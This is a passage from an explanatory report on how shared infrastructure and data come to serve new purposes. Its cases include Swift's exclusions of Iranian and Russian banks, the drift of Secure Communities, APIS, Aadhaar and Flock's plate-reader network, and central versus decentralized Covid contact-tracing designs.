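| 12 March 2022 | Regulation (EU) 2022/345 | Seven Russian entities |
| 20 March 2022 | Regulation (EU) 2022/398 | Three Belarusian entities |
| 14 June 2022 | Regulations (EU) 2022/879 and 2022/877 | Further Russian and Belarusian entities |

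The 2012 Iranian figure is a press count from DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012), because Swift's announcement gave no number. The 2022 figures leave out subsidiaries, which Swift also disconnected. That probably explains why Betaalvereniging, the Dutch payments association, counted 13 Russian banks in March (*Account-to-account payments to and from Russia and Belarus*, 2022).

### Weaponized interdependence

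Farrell and Newman call this use of a network weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. According to the theory, network effects and the pursuit of efficiency in ordinary commerce concentrate traffic on a few hubs, which are then hard for challengers to displace.

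A state with power over a hub can use it in two ways. It can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Because others must pass through the hub, the state can also cut them off or penalize them for using it, which is the chokepoint effect. This power goes beyond that of a large market. A foreign bank barred from a country's market can take its business elsewhere, but a country that controls a payment hub can interfere even with payments between two other countries.

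A state can use a concentrated network for control only if it has physical or legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that can put the hub to use. If several states share that authority, they may have to act together. The United States had a Treasury office with experience of enforcing sanctions and a statute that supported the subpoenas. Swift had its headquarters in the EU, but EU decision-making was fragmented, and Farrell and Newman think the EU probably would not have cut off Iran without American pressure. A state has little to take control of in a market with no central hub, such as the oil market.

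Farrell and Newman use the internet to test how much domestic institutions matter. About 300 undersea cables carried 97% of traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handled a huge share of the world's data. The United States collected intelligence from both on a large scale, but it rarely tried to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman say this was partly because it lacked legal tools to make internet companies exclude others. They also report that successive American governments thought an open internet served their interests. Either reason would have produced the same restraint, so the comparison cannot show how much the missing tools mattered.

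The second Iranian cut-off fits poorly with a narrow reading of the theory. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened new restrictions, while the EU opposed using Swift against Iran again. Farrell and Newman suggest that in 2012 Washington might have struggled to act alone against united European opposition, given Swift's location. Yet in November 2018 Swift suspended some Iranian banks. Swift calls the step "regrettable" and says it acted in the interest of the stability of the global financial system. According to Euromoney's *Banking*, most observers thought Swift was following American policy.

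Authority over a hub therefore requires the ability to punish its operator, even if the operator's home government disagrees. Ownership offered no protection in any of these cases. About 2,400 financial institutions own Swift and elect its board, and Russia's central bank belonged to a forum of central banks that discusses Swift's oversight. Swift says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions. That claim fits the events of 2012 and 2022 better than those of 2018, when Swift cited no law that obliged it to act.

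### Was the control legitimate?

Defenders of the exclusions can point to a public legal process. All 27 EU member states approved the 2012 decision in writing, according to EUbusiness' *SWIFT to cut services for Iran firms blacklisted by EU*, and the 2022 regulations responded to an invasion. Elected governments on both sides of the Atlantic supported the exclusions, which is some evidence of public support, though weaker than a vote or a poll. The exclusions were much more legitimate than the secret subpoenas or the 2018 suspension, if the standard is an open decision with a legal basis.

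The surveillance also had benefits. Levey said he could not remember a daily briefing without at least one terrorism lead from the program, and he credited it with an important role in the investigation that led to the capture of Hambali, who planned the 2002 Bali bombings. Levey was defending the program, and its details remained classified, but the European Commission, which had less reason than the Treasury to praise it, also judged it important and efficient after a joint review.

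These arguments can justify a particular use of the network, but they don't remove the danger of the next one. Swift's chief executive called the 2012 disconnection "extraordinary and unprecedented". Ten years later, with that precedent set, Swift disconnected the first Russian banks two weeks after governments agreed on the measure. Governments with weaker reasons can use the same capability if they have power over the operator.

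### Does the power wear out?

Using a chokepoint gives others a reason to build a way around it. Russia developed its SPFS messaging system after a 2014 threat to expel it from Swift, according to the law firm DLA Piper, and China has its own system, CIPS. China reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States moved to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains.

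In March 2022 neither rival payment system had Swift's global reach, and they did not necessarily offer the same functions, according to *Sanctions against Russia* (Gex and Vives 2022), an analysis for the French central bank. Excluded banks could try manual methods, but these were slower and required every bank involved in a payment to use the same one. A partner bank that helped them might itself breach the sanctions. The analysis was written in the month the first Russian banks were disconnected, too early to measure how much the rivals would grow in response.

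Swift kept growing after the first cut-offs. It carried more than 6.5 billion messages in 2016 and 10.6 billion in 2021, so the treatment of Iran evidently did not drive most users away. However, total traffic is a poor measure of leverage. Suppose that exclusion would cost a country's banks 100, and that a rival network would let them recover 60. Exclusion would then cost them only 40, even if the rival carried a tiny share of the world's payments. To weaken the threat of exclusion, Russia needs only its main trading partners to use an alternative.

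Farrell and Newman think Europe poses a larger risk to American power, because its governments control some hubs and could credibly build others. In 2018 Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, began to discuss independent European payment channels. The Russian exclusions did not test Europe's patience in the same way, because the United States and Europe acted together.

A bank that leaves Swift for CIPS or SPFS moves from a network subject to Belgian law and American pressure to one that the Chinese or Russian government could control. Joining several networks would make it harder for any one government to cut the bank off, but more governments could see some of its payments.

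## What happened to government data-sharing schemes that began as optional?

Swift was a private network that governments turned to their own purposes. Governments also set up or buy into data-sharing schemes, and often make participation optional at first. We can trace what happened next in three American schemes and one Indian one through official documents, court rulings and audits. These schemes are well documented largely because people fought over them, so they show how some optional schemes drifted but not how often this happens.

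In the American schemes, states, police departments or airlines chose whether to take part. The people whose data they passed on, such as arrested suspects and passing drivers, had little or no say. In India, each resident could choose, at least on paper.

### Fingerprints from local jails

When American police book someone into jail, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI, which checks for a criminal record or an outstanding warrant. Under the Secure Communities program, the FBI also passed the fingerprints to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which compared them with its immigration records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, could then ask the jail to hold the person.

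Secure Communities began in Harris County, Texas, in October 2008, according to *Communication Regarding Participation in Secure Communities* (2012), the DHS Office of Inspector General's review of what ICE had told states and localities. Congress had provided $200 million to find and remove deportable people convicted of crimes, and ICE planned to start with those convicted of violent and major drug offenses.

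ICE's plan did not address whether anyone had to take part. The agency then signed agreements with states, using a template from earlier programs. All 42 agreements that the inspector general reviewed allowed either side to end them on 30 days' notice. Over the next 14 months, officials defined participation in seven different ways.

| Date | What officials wrote about taking part |
|---|---|
| August 2009 | No state or locality has to |
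| March 2010 | Everyone is expected to by 2013; a locality that objects must arrange for its prints not to reach the Justice Department |
| April 2010 | Everyone is expected to by 2013; a locality may decline to receive the results, but ICE still gets them |
| July 2010 | A locality may take part fully, take part without receiving results, or wait until 2013 |
| August 2010 | A locality may ask for a later date or for removal from the plan |
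| September 2010 | A locality that declines must notify ICE and its state, and report suspected criminal aliens itself |
| October 2010 | Participation will be mandatory by 2013 (draft legal analysis) |

Under the March 2010 version, sheriffs had little room to refuse. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so a sheriff who wanted to keep prints from immigration officials would also have had to give up the criminal check, and might have released someone wanted for murder in another state. Few sheriffs could accept that, so once a single transmission served both purposes, the immigration check was mandatory in practice, whatever the agreements allowed.

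Officials did not announce the change when they made it. Scheindlin (2011), in *National Day Laborer Organizing Network v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a federal court ruling on access to the agencies' records, dated the decision to March 2010 at the latest. In September 2010 the Secretary of Homeland Security was still telling a member of Congress what a locality should do if it did not want to participate. On 6 October the Secretary told reporters that the department did not see the scheme as "an opt-in, opt-out program". Scheindlin noted that the department then insisted that opting out had never been possible. An internal memorandum dated 2 October, titled "Secure Communities Mandatory in 2013", served to justify a policy that officials had already chosen.

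In August 2011, less than three years after the launch, ICE's director cancelled every agreement and told governors that none had ever been necessary, because once a state voluntarily sent fingerprints to the federal government, one federal agency could pass them to another. ICE later traced this authority to a 2002 law, passed after the September 11 attacks, that required federal agencies to share information relevant to whether a person could enter or stay in the country. LAist reported that the cancellation changed little, because ICE kept receiving the fingerprints. By the end of the year the scheme covered 2,027 of the country's 3,181 jurisdictions.

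The DHS Office of Inspector General and Judge Scheindlin disagreed about whether officials had deceived anyone. The Inspector General found no evidence of intentional deception and blamed confusion inside ICE, starting with a 90-day deadline for writing the original plan. In November 2009 the program's staff drafted a memorandum to settle whether participation was voluntary, but senior officials did not understand its purpose and never gave it to the director for approval. In an earlier ruling in the same case, Scheindlin found "ample evidence" that the agencies had "gone out of their way to mislead the public", according to *District Court Rejects DHS and ICE FOIA Withholdings*, a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights, one of the plaintiffs.

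Some of the evidence is hard to explain as mere confusion. A letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, reproduced in the inspector general's report, quotes an ICE official's email of August 2009. The official wrote that the scheme would remain voluntary, and that ICE would maintain that position "until such time as localities begin to push back on participation". This suggests that at least one official regarded the voluntary terms as provisional from early on. But neither inquiry was a trial of anyone's intentions, and one email cannot establish what the whole agency planned.

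A companion review, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Operations of ICE's Secure Communities (Revised)* (2012), found that the scheme identified criminal aliens effectively and that officers mostly followed ICE's enforcement policy. But opposition kept growing. Governors and mayors refused to cooperate, and several federal courts found that jails could violate the Constitution by holding people at ICE's request without probable cause.

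On 20 November 2014 the department ended the program "as we know it" in a memorandum titled *Secure Communities* (Department of Homeland Security, 2014). Under its replacement, the Priority Enforcement Program, ICE would generally seek custody only of people who had been convicted of listed crimes or who threatened national security. It would also normally ask jails to notify it before releasing someone, instead of asking them to hold the person longer. Local resistance had succeeded in limiting what ICE asked of jailers, but the memorandum kept the fingerprint feed, which needed only data that the FBI already had.

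This made the reform easy to undo, since the government didn't need to rebuild a network or win back 3,181 jurisdictions. In January 2017 President Trump ordered the department to bring back Secure Communities (Federal Register, *Enhancing Public Safety in the Interior of the United States*, 2017). The new priorities covered people charged with any crime, even if not convicted, and people who had committed a chargeable offense without being charged. President Biden revoked the order, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's enforcement policy (Federal Register, 2025). Migration Information Source's *Seeking to Ramp Up Deportations* reported that year that Trump had restored the broad priorities of his first term but had not reinstated Secure Communities.

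### Passenger lists

The Advance Passenger Information System (APIS) began in 1988 as a cooperative project between the US Customs Service, the immigration service and the airlines, according to the business-aviation association NBAA. The government's privacy assessment gives the date as 1989. Airlines sent passengers' names, birth dates and passport details to Customs during the flight, and officials checked them against law enforcement databases before the plane landed. Passengers on participating flights got through the airport faster.

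Customs made joining cheaper for airlines by lending them more than 16,000 passport readers, according to the agency's late 2001 article *New law makes APIS a must for international air carriers*. By 1 November 2001 it was receiving data on 87% of incoming air passengers, not counting those whom American officials had already cleared abroad. In thirteen years the voluntary scheme had come to cover most travelers, but the remaining gap looked much more serious after the attacks of 11 September.

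On 19 November 2001, President Bush signed a law requiring airlines to start sending electronic lists of passengers and crew within 60 days (now *49 USC 44909*). On 29 November, with seven weeks left, the Customs commissioner asked the remaining airlines to comply immediately. Customs penalized flights that still sent no data by withholding quick clearance, which had started as a reward for joining the scheme. Inspectors examined every passenger and bag on those flights and suspended the usual five-minute limit for clearing each person.

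The penalty also had a practical justification. A Customs official at New York's Kennedy airport said that, without the lists, inspectors could judge the threat from a flight only by interviewing and examining each passenger. Airlines that withheld data therefore faced more suspicion, much as silent firms do in unravelling, except that here the government set the penalty.

Mandatory data-sharing then spread to more travelers. An interim rule in December 2001 covered commercial flights into the United States, and a final rule in April 2005 added departing flights and commercial ships. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment and Privacy Policy* (2005), a foreign traveler who refused to provide the information could not enter the country, and an airline could refuse to carry an American who withheld it. A later department notice extended the requirement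 to private aircraft.

The uses of the data expanded less dramatically than the requirement to provide it. Officials had checked passengers against law enforcement records from the beginning. By 2005 they were also screening for terrorism and could share the data with state, local or foreign agencies that enforced other laws. The system deleted the data within 12 months, but copies of some of it went to two other databases. The government could keep those copies for up to 50 years in one and for 100 years in the other.

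The law came thirteen years after the voluntary start, and it has lasted. The Department of Homeland Security still relied on the 2001 act in a rule it proposed in 2023. Most airlines had already joined before the crisis, so although the sudden tightening and the lack of any later retreat look like the ratchet, the crisis explains less than the dates suggest. It mainly brought in the last 13% of passengers and took away every airline's freedom to leave.

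Congress voted to make the scheme compulsory, so "function creep" is the wrong name for the change. Agencies published rules to carry out the mandate, including a proposal in January 2003 to cover departures and ships. One weakness in the process was that the privacy assessment appeared on the same day as the final rule of 2005, too late for public comments on it to influence that rule. But anyone who read the statute could see that Congress had turned a voluntary scheme into a legal duty, and why.

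APIS also contains a small counterexample, since the requirement to share data did not automatically spread from one industry to others that cross the same borders. Customs and Border Protection's *Privacy Impact Assessment*, written after the system had become compulsory for aircraft and ships, still described submitting rail and bus passenger lists as voluntary.

### Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to a resident's photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. The government created the Unique Identification Authority of India in 2009 to run the scheme, which had no statute of its own, and the first residents received their numbers in September 2010. In a 2010 strategy paper, the authority planned not to require enrolment and expected demand to come from the benefits and services that other agencies would tie to the number. It left those agencies, including ministries and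 state governments, free to make enrolment compulsory and to decide what people would lose by refusing.

Some of those agencies soon began to require the number, and opponents went to court. In September 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking one. In August 2015 it repeated that enrolment was voluntary and limited the number's use to food rations and subsidized fuel. That October it allowed four more uses, including a rural employment program and pensions, but kept enrolment voluntary.

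In March 2016, Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act, which allowed governments to require an Aadhaar number from people claiming centrally funded subsidies and benefits. Families who depended on subsidized grain had little choice but to comply. In 2017 the requirements spread to people who claimed no benefits. A change to the tax law made the number necessary for filing returns from July, less than seven years after the first voluntary enrolment. The telecommunications department told phone companies to verify their existing customers with it, and new money-laundering rules required banks to do the same.

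In September 2018, a five-judge bench of the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* and allowed the government to go on requiring it for welfare and tax. The majority struck down the phone requirement, which no law authorized, and the bank requirement, which it considered disproportionate. It also struck down the part of the act that let private companies use the system to verify people under a contract, and it cut the time the authority could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months.

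There was also a dispute over how openly Parliament had acted. The government had passed the 2016 Aadhaar act as a money bill, which the upper house can delay briefly but cannot block. The lower house rejected the amendments that the upper house proposed. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who dissented in 2018, considered this use of the procedure a fraud on the constitution and would have struck down the entire act. In 2019 a different bench questioned the majority's reasoning about money bills and referred the issue to a larger one. The court refused in 2021 to reopen its 2018 judgment on Aadhaar, again over Chandrachud's dissent.

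Parliament partly reversed the court's limits within a year. A 2019 amendment allowed banks and phone companies to use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed, and required them to accept other forms of identification. In January 2025 the government issued rules letting other private companies apply to use the system for broadly defined purposes, including making residents' lives easier. These uses are voluntary, but whether they stay so in practice depends on how much slower the alternative is. A phone shop that can verify a fingerprint in seconds has little reason to improve its paper application process.

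The tax requirement became stricter in July 2023, when the government began deactivating the tax numbers of people who had not linked them to Aadhaar, with some exemptions. A new income tax law, which took effect in April 2026, kept the link. Litigation restored people's choice in some private transactions, but refusing to use an Aadhaar number came to have more serious consequences in dealings with the state.

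### License plates

Automated license-plate readers photograph passing cars and record the plate, time and place. The largest American supplier, Flock Safety, has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The company counts more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026).

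Police departments buy license plate cameras to solve local crimes, and each department can choose to let others search its records. So many have done so that police can now search a national database, which they have used to look for a Texas woman who had had an abortion. In *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, 2026), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, calls the database "an inherently authoritarian infrastructure".

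In May 2025 journalists revealed that local officers were running national searches for ICE, which therefore did not need its own access, as Stanley (2025) recounts in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*. State and local police had reportedly made more than 4,000 such searches since June 2024, according to Migration Information Source. In Texas, The Barbed Wire's *Will Cities Stop Using AI License Plate Readers?* found at least 180 immigration-related searches by at least five agencies. These figures are probably too low, because they depend on the reasons officers typed into the system, some of which were vague or meaningless.

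A city that shares its camera data with many departments relies on the discretion of all of them. If it shares with 500 departments, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of running a search the city would forbid, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is over 99%. Cities can also get their own settings wrong. Dayton, Ohio, shared camera data for immigration enforcement, apparently by accident. It then paid $30,000 for an audit and covered its cameras with bags, according to Raw Story's *Cities are taking a surprising step*, which drew on reporting by 404 Media.

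No legislature or city council had to approve the new use. It happened because federal priorities changed and one more search required almost no additional resources. In 2019, the ACLU's Northern California branch had already described how ICE was using a similar system run by Motorola, one of Flock's competitors.

California law prohibits police from sharing license plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and the state's attorney general told police to stop after the ACLU and its allies complained to more than 70 departments. A class action filed by December 2026 accuses Flock of letting those agencies search Californian data anyway, according to *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegation. *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (Braga, 2026) explains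 that Flock's contracts in Connecticut bar it from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. The Gazette reported that conservative-led Arkansas, Idaho and Montana had also passed laws to protect data from plate readers.

A simpler remedy is for cities to leave Flock. Stateline, citing an activist group's count, reported that more than 50 communities and agencies cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras between January and August 2026. More followed in October. The council of Avon, Colorado, voted four to three to cancel, and the sheriff's department in Custer County, also in Colorado, cited how police nationwide had used such databases, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). Police departments can evidently leave and still function. But 50 departures are about 1% of Flock's police customers, and people in a city that leaves will still drive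 past cameras elsewhere. Stanley warns that a city that only changes supplier may gain nothing, because Flock's competitors raise many of the same problems.

The pressure led Flock to change its terms. In August 2026 it announced that communities could allow outside agencies' searches for some offenses and block them for others, such as immigration violations. It began recommending that police keep data for seven days instead of 30, though existing customers could keep their old settings. By the end of the year it planned to require a case code for each search, except in emergencies, and to make all police customers use a tool that flags unusual searches.

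That tool can catch some abuse. In Savannah, Georgia, it exposed searches for relatives and acquaintances, and the police department fired four officers and two civilian employees. But the tool may not catch an officer who searches for ICE and enters the code of a real criminal case. The search would look normal, and the filter can block it only if the officer discloses its real purpose.

### How far each scheme drifted

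The table scores how much each scheme changed from its original terms to its latest documented position. A score of 0 means little or no change, 1 a limited change and 2 a large one. For the American schemes, compulsion refers to the police forces or airlines that supply the data.

| Scheme | Purpose | Compulsion | Control | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Communities | 2 | 2 | 2 | Low cost of adding a use |
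| APIS | 1 | 2 | 0 | Conditional benefits, then a crisis |
| Aadhaar | 2 | 2 | 0 | Conditional benefits |
| Flock's network | 2 | 0 | 1 | Low cost of adding a use |

Control scores lowest overall because central operators ran these systems from the start. Customs always received the passenger lists, and a single authority has always run Aadhaar. Flock gets a 1 because departments still decide whom to share with, although joining the network put their records in one company's database. Secure Communities is the only case in which one party took a formal power away from the others, when ICE cancelled the agreements that states could have ended. In the other cases, the danger came more from new demands on an already central operator than from a gradual loss of shared control.

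The FBI already held the fingerprints and police already had Flock accounts, so those two schemes could expand at low cost, with no natural point at which someone had to ask permission. Adding each Aadhaar user also cost little, but its growth depended more on what people would lose without the number, so the court's limits on requiring it for phones and banks made a practical difference.

The term "function creep" fits Secure Communities best. Congress had ordered federal databases to share information, but it had not publicly decided that counties could no longer decline, and officials denied that anything had changed. The term also fits immigration searches through Flock in places that bought cameras for local crime, unless the council knowingly approved such sharing. For Aadhaar, it depends on the use. The 2017 phone requirement was function creep because a department imposed it by circular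 while the number was still voluntary under the Supreme Court's orders. The tax requirement was not, because Parliament enacted it by statute and the Court upheld it. People who object to that requirement, or to compulsory passenger lists, have to argue that the law is wrong rather than that it was introduced without public notice.

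## Can technical design keep shared data from being put to new uses?

Immigration officials could easily reuse fingerprints and license-plate records because somebody had already collected them. Data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only what the original purpose requires, limits such reuse even if officials later break a promise or amend a law, because they cannot search records that nobody kept.

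Covid-19 contact tracing is a useful test of this idea because governments adopted different designs for similar purposes within months of each other. Health officials wanted to warn people who had been near an infected person, but interviewing patients took time, and patients could not name strangers who had sat beside them on a bus. Smartphones could record which other phones came close, but designers disagreed about where to keep and compare those records.

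### Two ways to find a contact

Suppose two strangers sit together on a bus on Monday, and one tests positive on Thursday. In a central design, such as Singapore's TraceTogether, a server holds a permanent identifier for each user and turns it into temporary codes, which it sends to that user's phone. The passengers' phones broadcast their codes over Bluetooth, and each stores the other's code with the time and length of the contact. After the diagnosis, the patient can choose to upload the phone's list. The server issued the codes, so it can match each one to a permanent identifier, and the health authority can warn the other passenger.

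The health authority now also has a record that these two people met. As more patients upload their lists, whoever runs the server can work out who spends time with whom, including people who never caught the virus.

A group of mostly European researchers proposed an alternative called DP-3T. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, describe three versions, of which the simplest works like this:

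1. Each phone creates its own secret key and replaces it daily. The key for day *t* is SK(*t*) = H(SK(*t* − 1)), where H is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Anyone who has Monday's key can calculate Tuesday's, but not Sunday's.
2. The phone uses the day's key to generate random-looking codes. If it changes code every 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day.
3. Phones broadcast their codes and store the ones they receive, with the date and signal strength, for 14 days.
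4. A patient who tests positive can upload the key for the first day on which they were contagious. The phone uploads nothing about the people they met, and then starts again with an unrelated key.
5. The server publishes the patient's key. Every other phone downloads it, recreates the patient's codes and checks them against its own list. If the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns its owner.

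If 1,000 patients had each met 40 other users, the server in a centralized contact-tracing system would receive 40,000 contact records. A DP-3T server would hold 34 bytes per patient, or 34 kilobytes, and no contacts. A court could order the operator to hand over everything on the server and still not learn who had met whom. The data also expires after 14 days, so the server empties once people stop using the system, without anyone having to vote to end it.

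Apple and Google adopted the core of this design in their joint exposure notification system for smartphones. Their version generates a new random key each day instead of deriving it from the previous day's key.

The decentralized design has its own privacy problem because it publishes patients' keys to everyone. Someone could place Bluetooth receivers around a neighborhood, record the codes that pass, and later use the published keys to trace an infected person's movements. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) criticized DP-3T for revealing too much about infected users to the public. Troncoso and colleagues' other two versions make such tracking harder but require phones to download more data. The phones also hold some evidence of contact, so police who seized two of them and could read the stored keys and codes could check whether their owners had been close in the past two weeks.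 But they would have to seize each phone, whereas a central database lets them look up thousands of people at once.

### TraceTogether

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's digital government program, assured the public that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, according to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* Other ministers said the same. In October the government announced that people would have to use TraceTogether to check in at public venues.

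The assurance was wrong. Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament on 4 January 2021 that the Criminal Procedure Code empowered police to obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, Balakrishnan said that police had used the data once, in a murder investigation (Malay Mail, 2021). Balakrishnan also admitted to having forgotten about the code when making the promise, according to a speech by an opposition member of Parliament (Workers' Party, 2021). The member asked why nobody else in the government had corrected the error for months.

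This new use required no change to the software or the law, because the police already had a general power to demand data and the central design meant there was data they could obtain with it.

The government admitted its error on 8 January and announced a law to limit police access. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) argued that completely denying police the data when someone had committed a serious crime would be against the public interest. The law, which Parliament debated that February, let police use the data only for seven categories of serious offense. The limit also covered SafeEntry, the country's venue check-in system.

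This law allowed the police more access to the data than the ministers had promised, but less than the Criminal Procedure Code already allowed. Home affairs minister Shanmugam (2022) reported in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that, up to April 2022, the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020.

The disclosure seems to have damaged people's opinion of the system without reducing its use. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* reports a survey that asked people whether they used TraceTogether and what worried them about contact-tracing technology. Their comments were most negative in January 2021, when the media reported the police access. Yet by mid-February, 93 of 99 older respondents and 100 of 116 younger ones were using TraceTogether.

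These samples are small, and the high uptake is poor evidence of trust because use rose rapidly after the government announced the compulsory check-ins. People who disliked the police access still had to check in to enter shops and offices. A separate study based on surveys and interviews, *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, found that people who trusted the government had fewer privacy concerns about TraceTogether. One interviewee who distrusted the government mentioned the broken promise.

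### Luca and the Corona-Warn-App

Germany used a central and a decentralized system at the same time. Luca, the central one, was a privately developed app that replaced the paper forms on which restaurant guests had to write their contact details. Guests scanned a code when they arrived and checked out when they left. Luca's server stored a record of every visit, linked to a permanent pseudonym and the guest's encrypted contact details, according to *Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System* (2021). The health office and the venue both had to agree before anyone could decrypt the details. From November 2020, federal law prohibited using such contact data for anything except tracing infections, a legal protection that TraceTogether had lacked at first.

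Police in Mainz still got the data when they were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall near a tavern in late November 2021. With the prosecutors' agreement, they asked the local health office for the Luca guest list, and the office sent them a spreadsheet with the details of 48 people. Officers contacted some of them and also took copies of 21 paper forms from the tavern. These figures come from LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), the annual report of the state's data protection commissioner. Early accounts had put the number of people on the Luca list at 21.

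DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reported that the company behind Luca said it routinely refused police requests. But the police went to an office that was entitled to obtain readable records for another purpose, so they did not have to break the encryption. Requiring two parties to consent prevents either from acting alone, although it does little if both go along with an improper request.

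Officials disagreed about whether prosecutors were allowed to use contact data from the Luca app. By January 2022 the authorities involved had conceded that the use was not permitted, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). Two months later the state's justice minister reported that the chief prosecutor in Koblenz had reviewed the case and considered the access lawful. But the state's data protection commissioner ruled it unlawful and lodged a formal objection with the justice ministry.

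The federal government's Corona-Warn-App used the Apple and Google system. Its central server had no guest or contact lists, so the Mainz police could not have obtained one from any office, whatever the law allowed. But health offices couldn't obtain one either. In May 2021, the office of Rhineland-Palatinate's premier explained that health offices could not use the app to trace contacts because it collected no personal contact data, while Luca connected to them directly (Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, 2021).

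Luca data can also be compared with paper contact forms within one state and under the same law. The Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022) found that Mainz was the only case in the state in which prosecutors had obtained Luca data. The other cases all involved paper forms. Some were investigations of serious crimes, including two attempted killings, but in one, police used a form to identify the man who had filled it in as the suspect in a sexual insult to a waitress. Prosecutors dropped that case because they thought they could not lawfully use the form. Police had been using paper guest lists across Germany since at least July 2020, so the reuse of such data did not begin with the app. Luca's encryption and the company's refusals may have kept the number of Luca cases down, although the ministry did not compare how many requests police had made for each kind of record.

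Some politicians called on people to delete Luca after the Mainz case. Rhineland-Palatinate cancelled its contract, and Bavaria announced in January 2022 that it would rely on anonymous tracing through the Corona-Warn-App. It is hard to tell how much the scandal contributed to these decisions, because Bavaria cited the Omicron variant and Rhineland-Palatinate had stopped requiring restaurants to register their guests.

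### The price of holding less data

| System | What the central server held | Police use | Main limit on new uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Contacts uploaded by patients, traceable to users | One request reported by April 2022 | A promise, then a statute |
| Luca | Every visit, with encrypted contact details | One known case in Rhineland-Palatinate | Encryption and a federal ban |
| Corona-Warn-App | Keys uploaded by patients | No contact list to obtain | Contact data stayed on phones |

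Two police requests are far too few to estimate how often officials misuse central records. Singapore and Germany also differ in their laws and levels of trust in government. The two German apps are easier to compare, but they did different jobs. Luca gave health offices the names that venues had to collect, while the Corona-Warn-App warned users anonymously. Part of the difference in risk therefore comes from what governments wanted the apps to do.

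The case for data minimization holds however many incidents there are, because no order can extract a central record that doesn't exist. The incidents are evidence that officials will ask for records that do exist, even despite a public promise, as in Singapore, or an explicit legal ban, as in Germany. Minimization also protects past data in a way that a legal limit cannot. A new law can open years of stored records at once, but if those records were never kept, new software can only start collecting data from the day people install it.

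Health authorities gave up useful information in exchange. *A Survey of Requirements for COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies. Part I* (2020), which gathers press commentary from the time, quotes supporters of central systems who expected the data to reveal clusters of infection and people who infected many others. One commentator wrote that the decentralized model "leaves the authorities blind". Troncoso and colleagues deliberately accepted much of this loss. They did not try to locate hotspots, check whether patients stayed at home or supply data for research. They also doubted that the lost data was as valuable as it seemed, because a record that two phones were close cannot show who infected whom.

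Designers who minimize data have to decide in advance which questions nobody will be able to answer with it. That is easier when the purpose is narrow and well understood than in a new pandemic, when officials don't yet know what information they will need. Proposals to split identity records for AI agents among several holders, or to verify AI chips without exposing their users' work, involve a similar choice.

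### Apple and Google as gatekeepers

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) at first wanted its contact-tracing app for England and Wales to use a central database, because that would allow more analysis. But the app kept going to sleep when people weren't actively using it, and only Apple and Google could fix that. The NHS dropped the central design within months and adopted the companies' system, according to Meyer (2021), in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing*.

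Apple and Google required health authorities to sign legal agreements that their apps would serve only the coronavirus response, ask for users' consent and not request access to a phone's location, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google tell health departments their privacy requirements for coronavirus tracking*. Google's *Exposure Notifications Service Additional Terms* limited each country to one app unless the country had a regional approach or Google permitted otherwise.

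In April 2021 Apple and Google used this power to block an update to the NHS's app. The app already let people scan a code at restaurants and shops, and kept the list of visits on the phone. The update would have encouraged infected users to upload that list so that the NHS could alert other visitors faster. The companies rejected it because they did not allow apps built on their system to collect location data.

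DP-3T's cryptography could not have prevented this change. An app can match random codes privately and still prompt its user to upload a list of restaurants. Two companies stopped the NHS from expanding the app's purpose. They had written a rule that prohibited the change, and they could enforce it because every update had to go through them.

Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization, said that the companies' ability to block the government "should make us concerned", but he also worried about how much personal data the government wanted. British voters can vote out the government that oversees the NHS, but they have no comparable way to remove the managers of Apple or Google. However, the companies had published their rule before the dispute, and it gave users a protection that their own government was trying to weaken.

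Scotland avoided the conflict by running a separate check-in app, which let users share their visits with health officials. Apple and Google's rules applied only to the app that used their system, so a government could still collect such data in another app. A government could accept that restriction for restaurant visits, but the NHS had found no way to make Bluetooth tracing keep working with the phone in someone's pocket without the companies' system.

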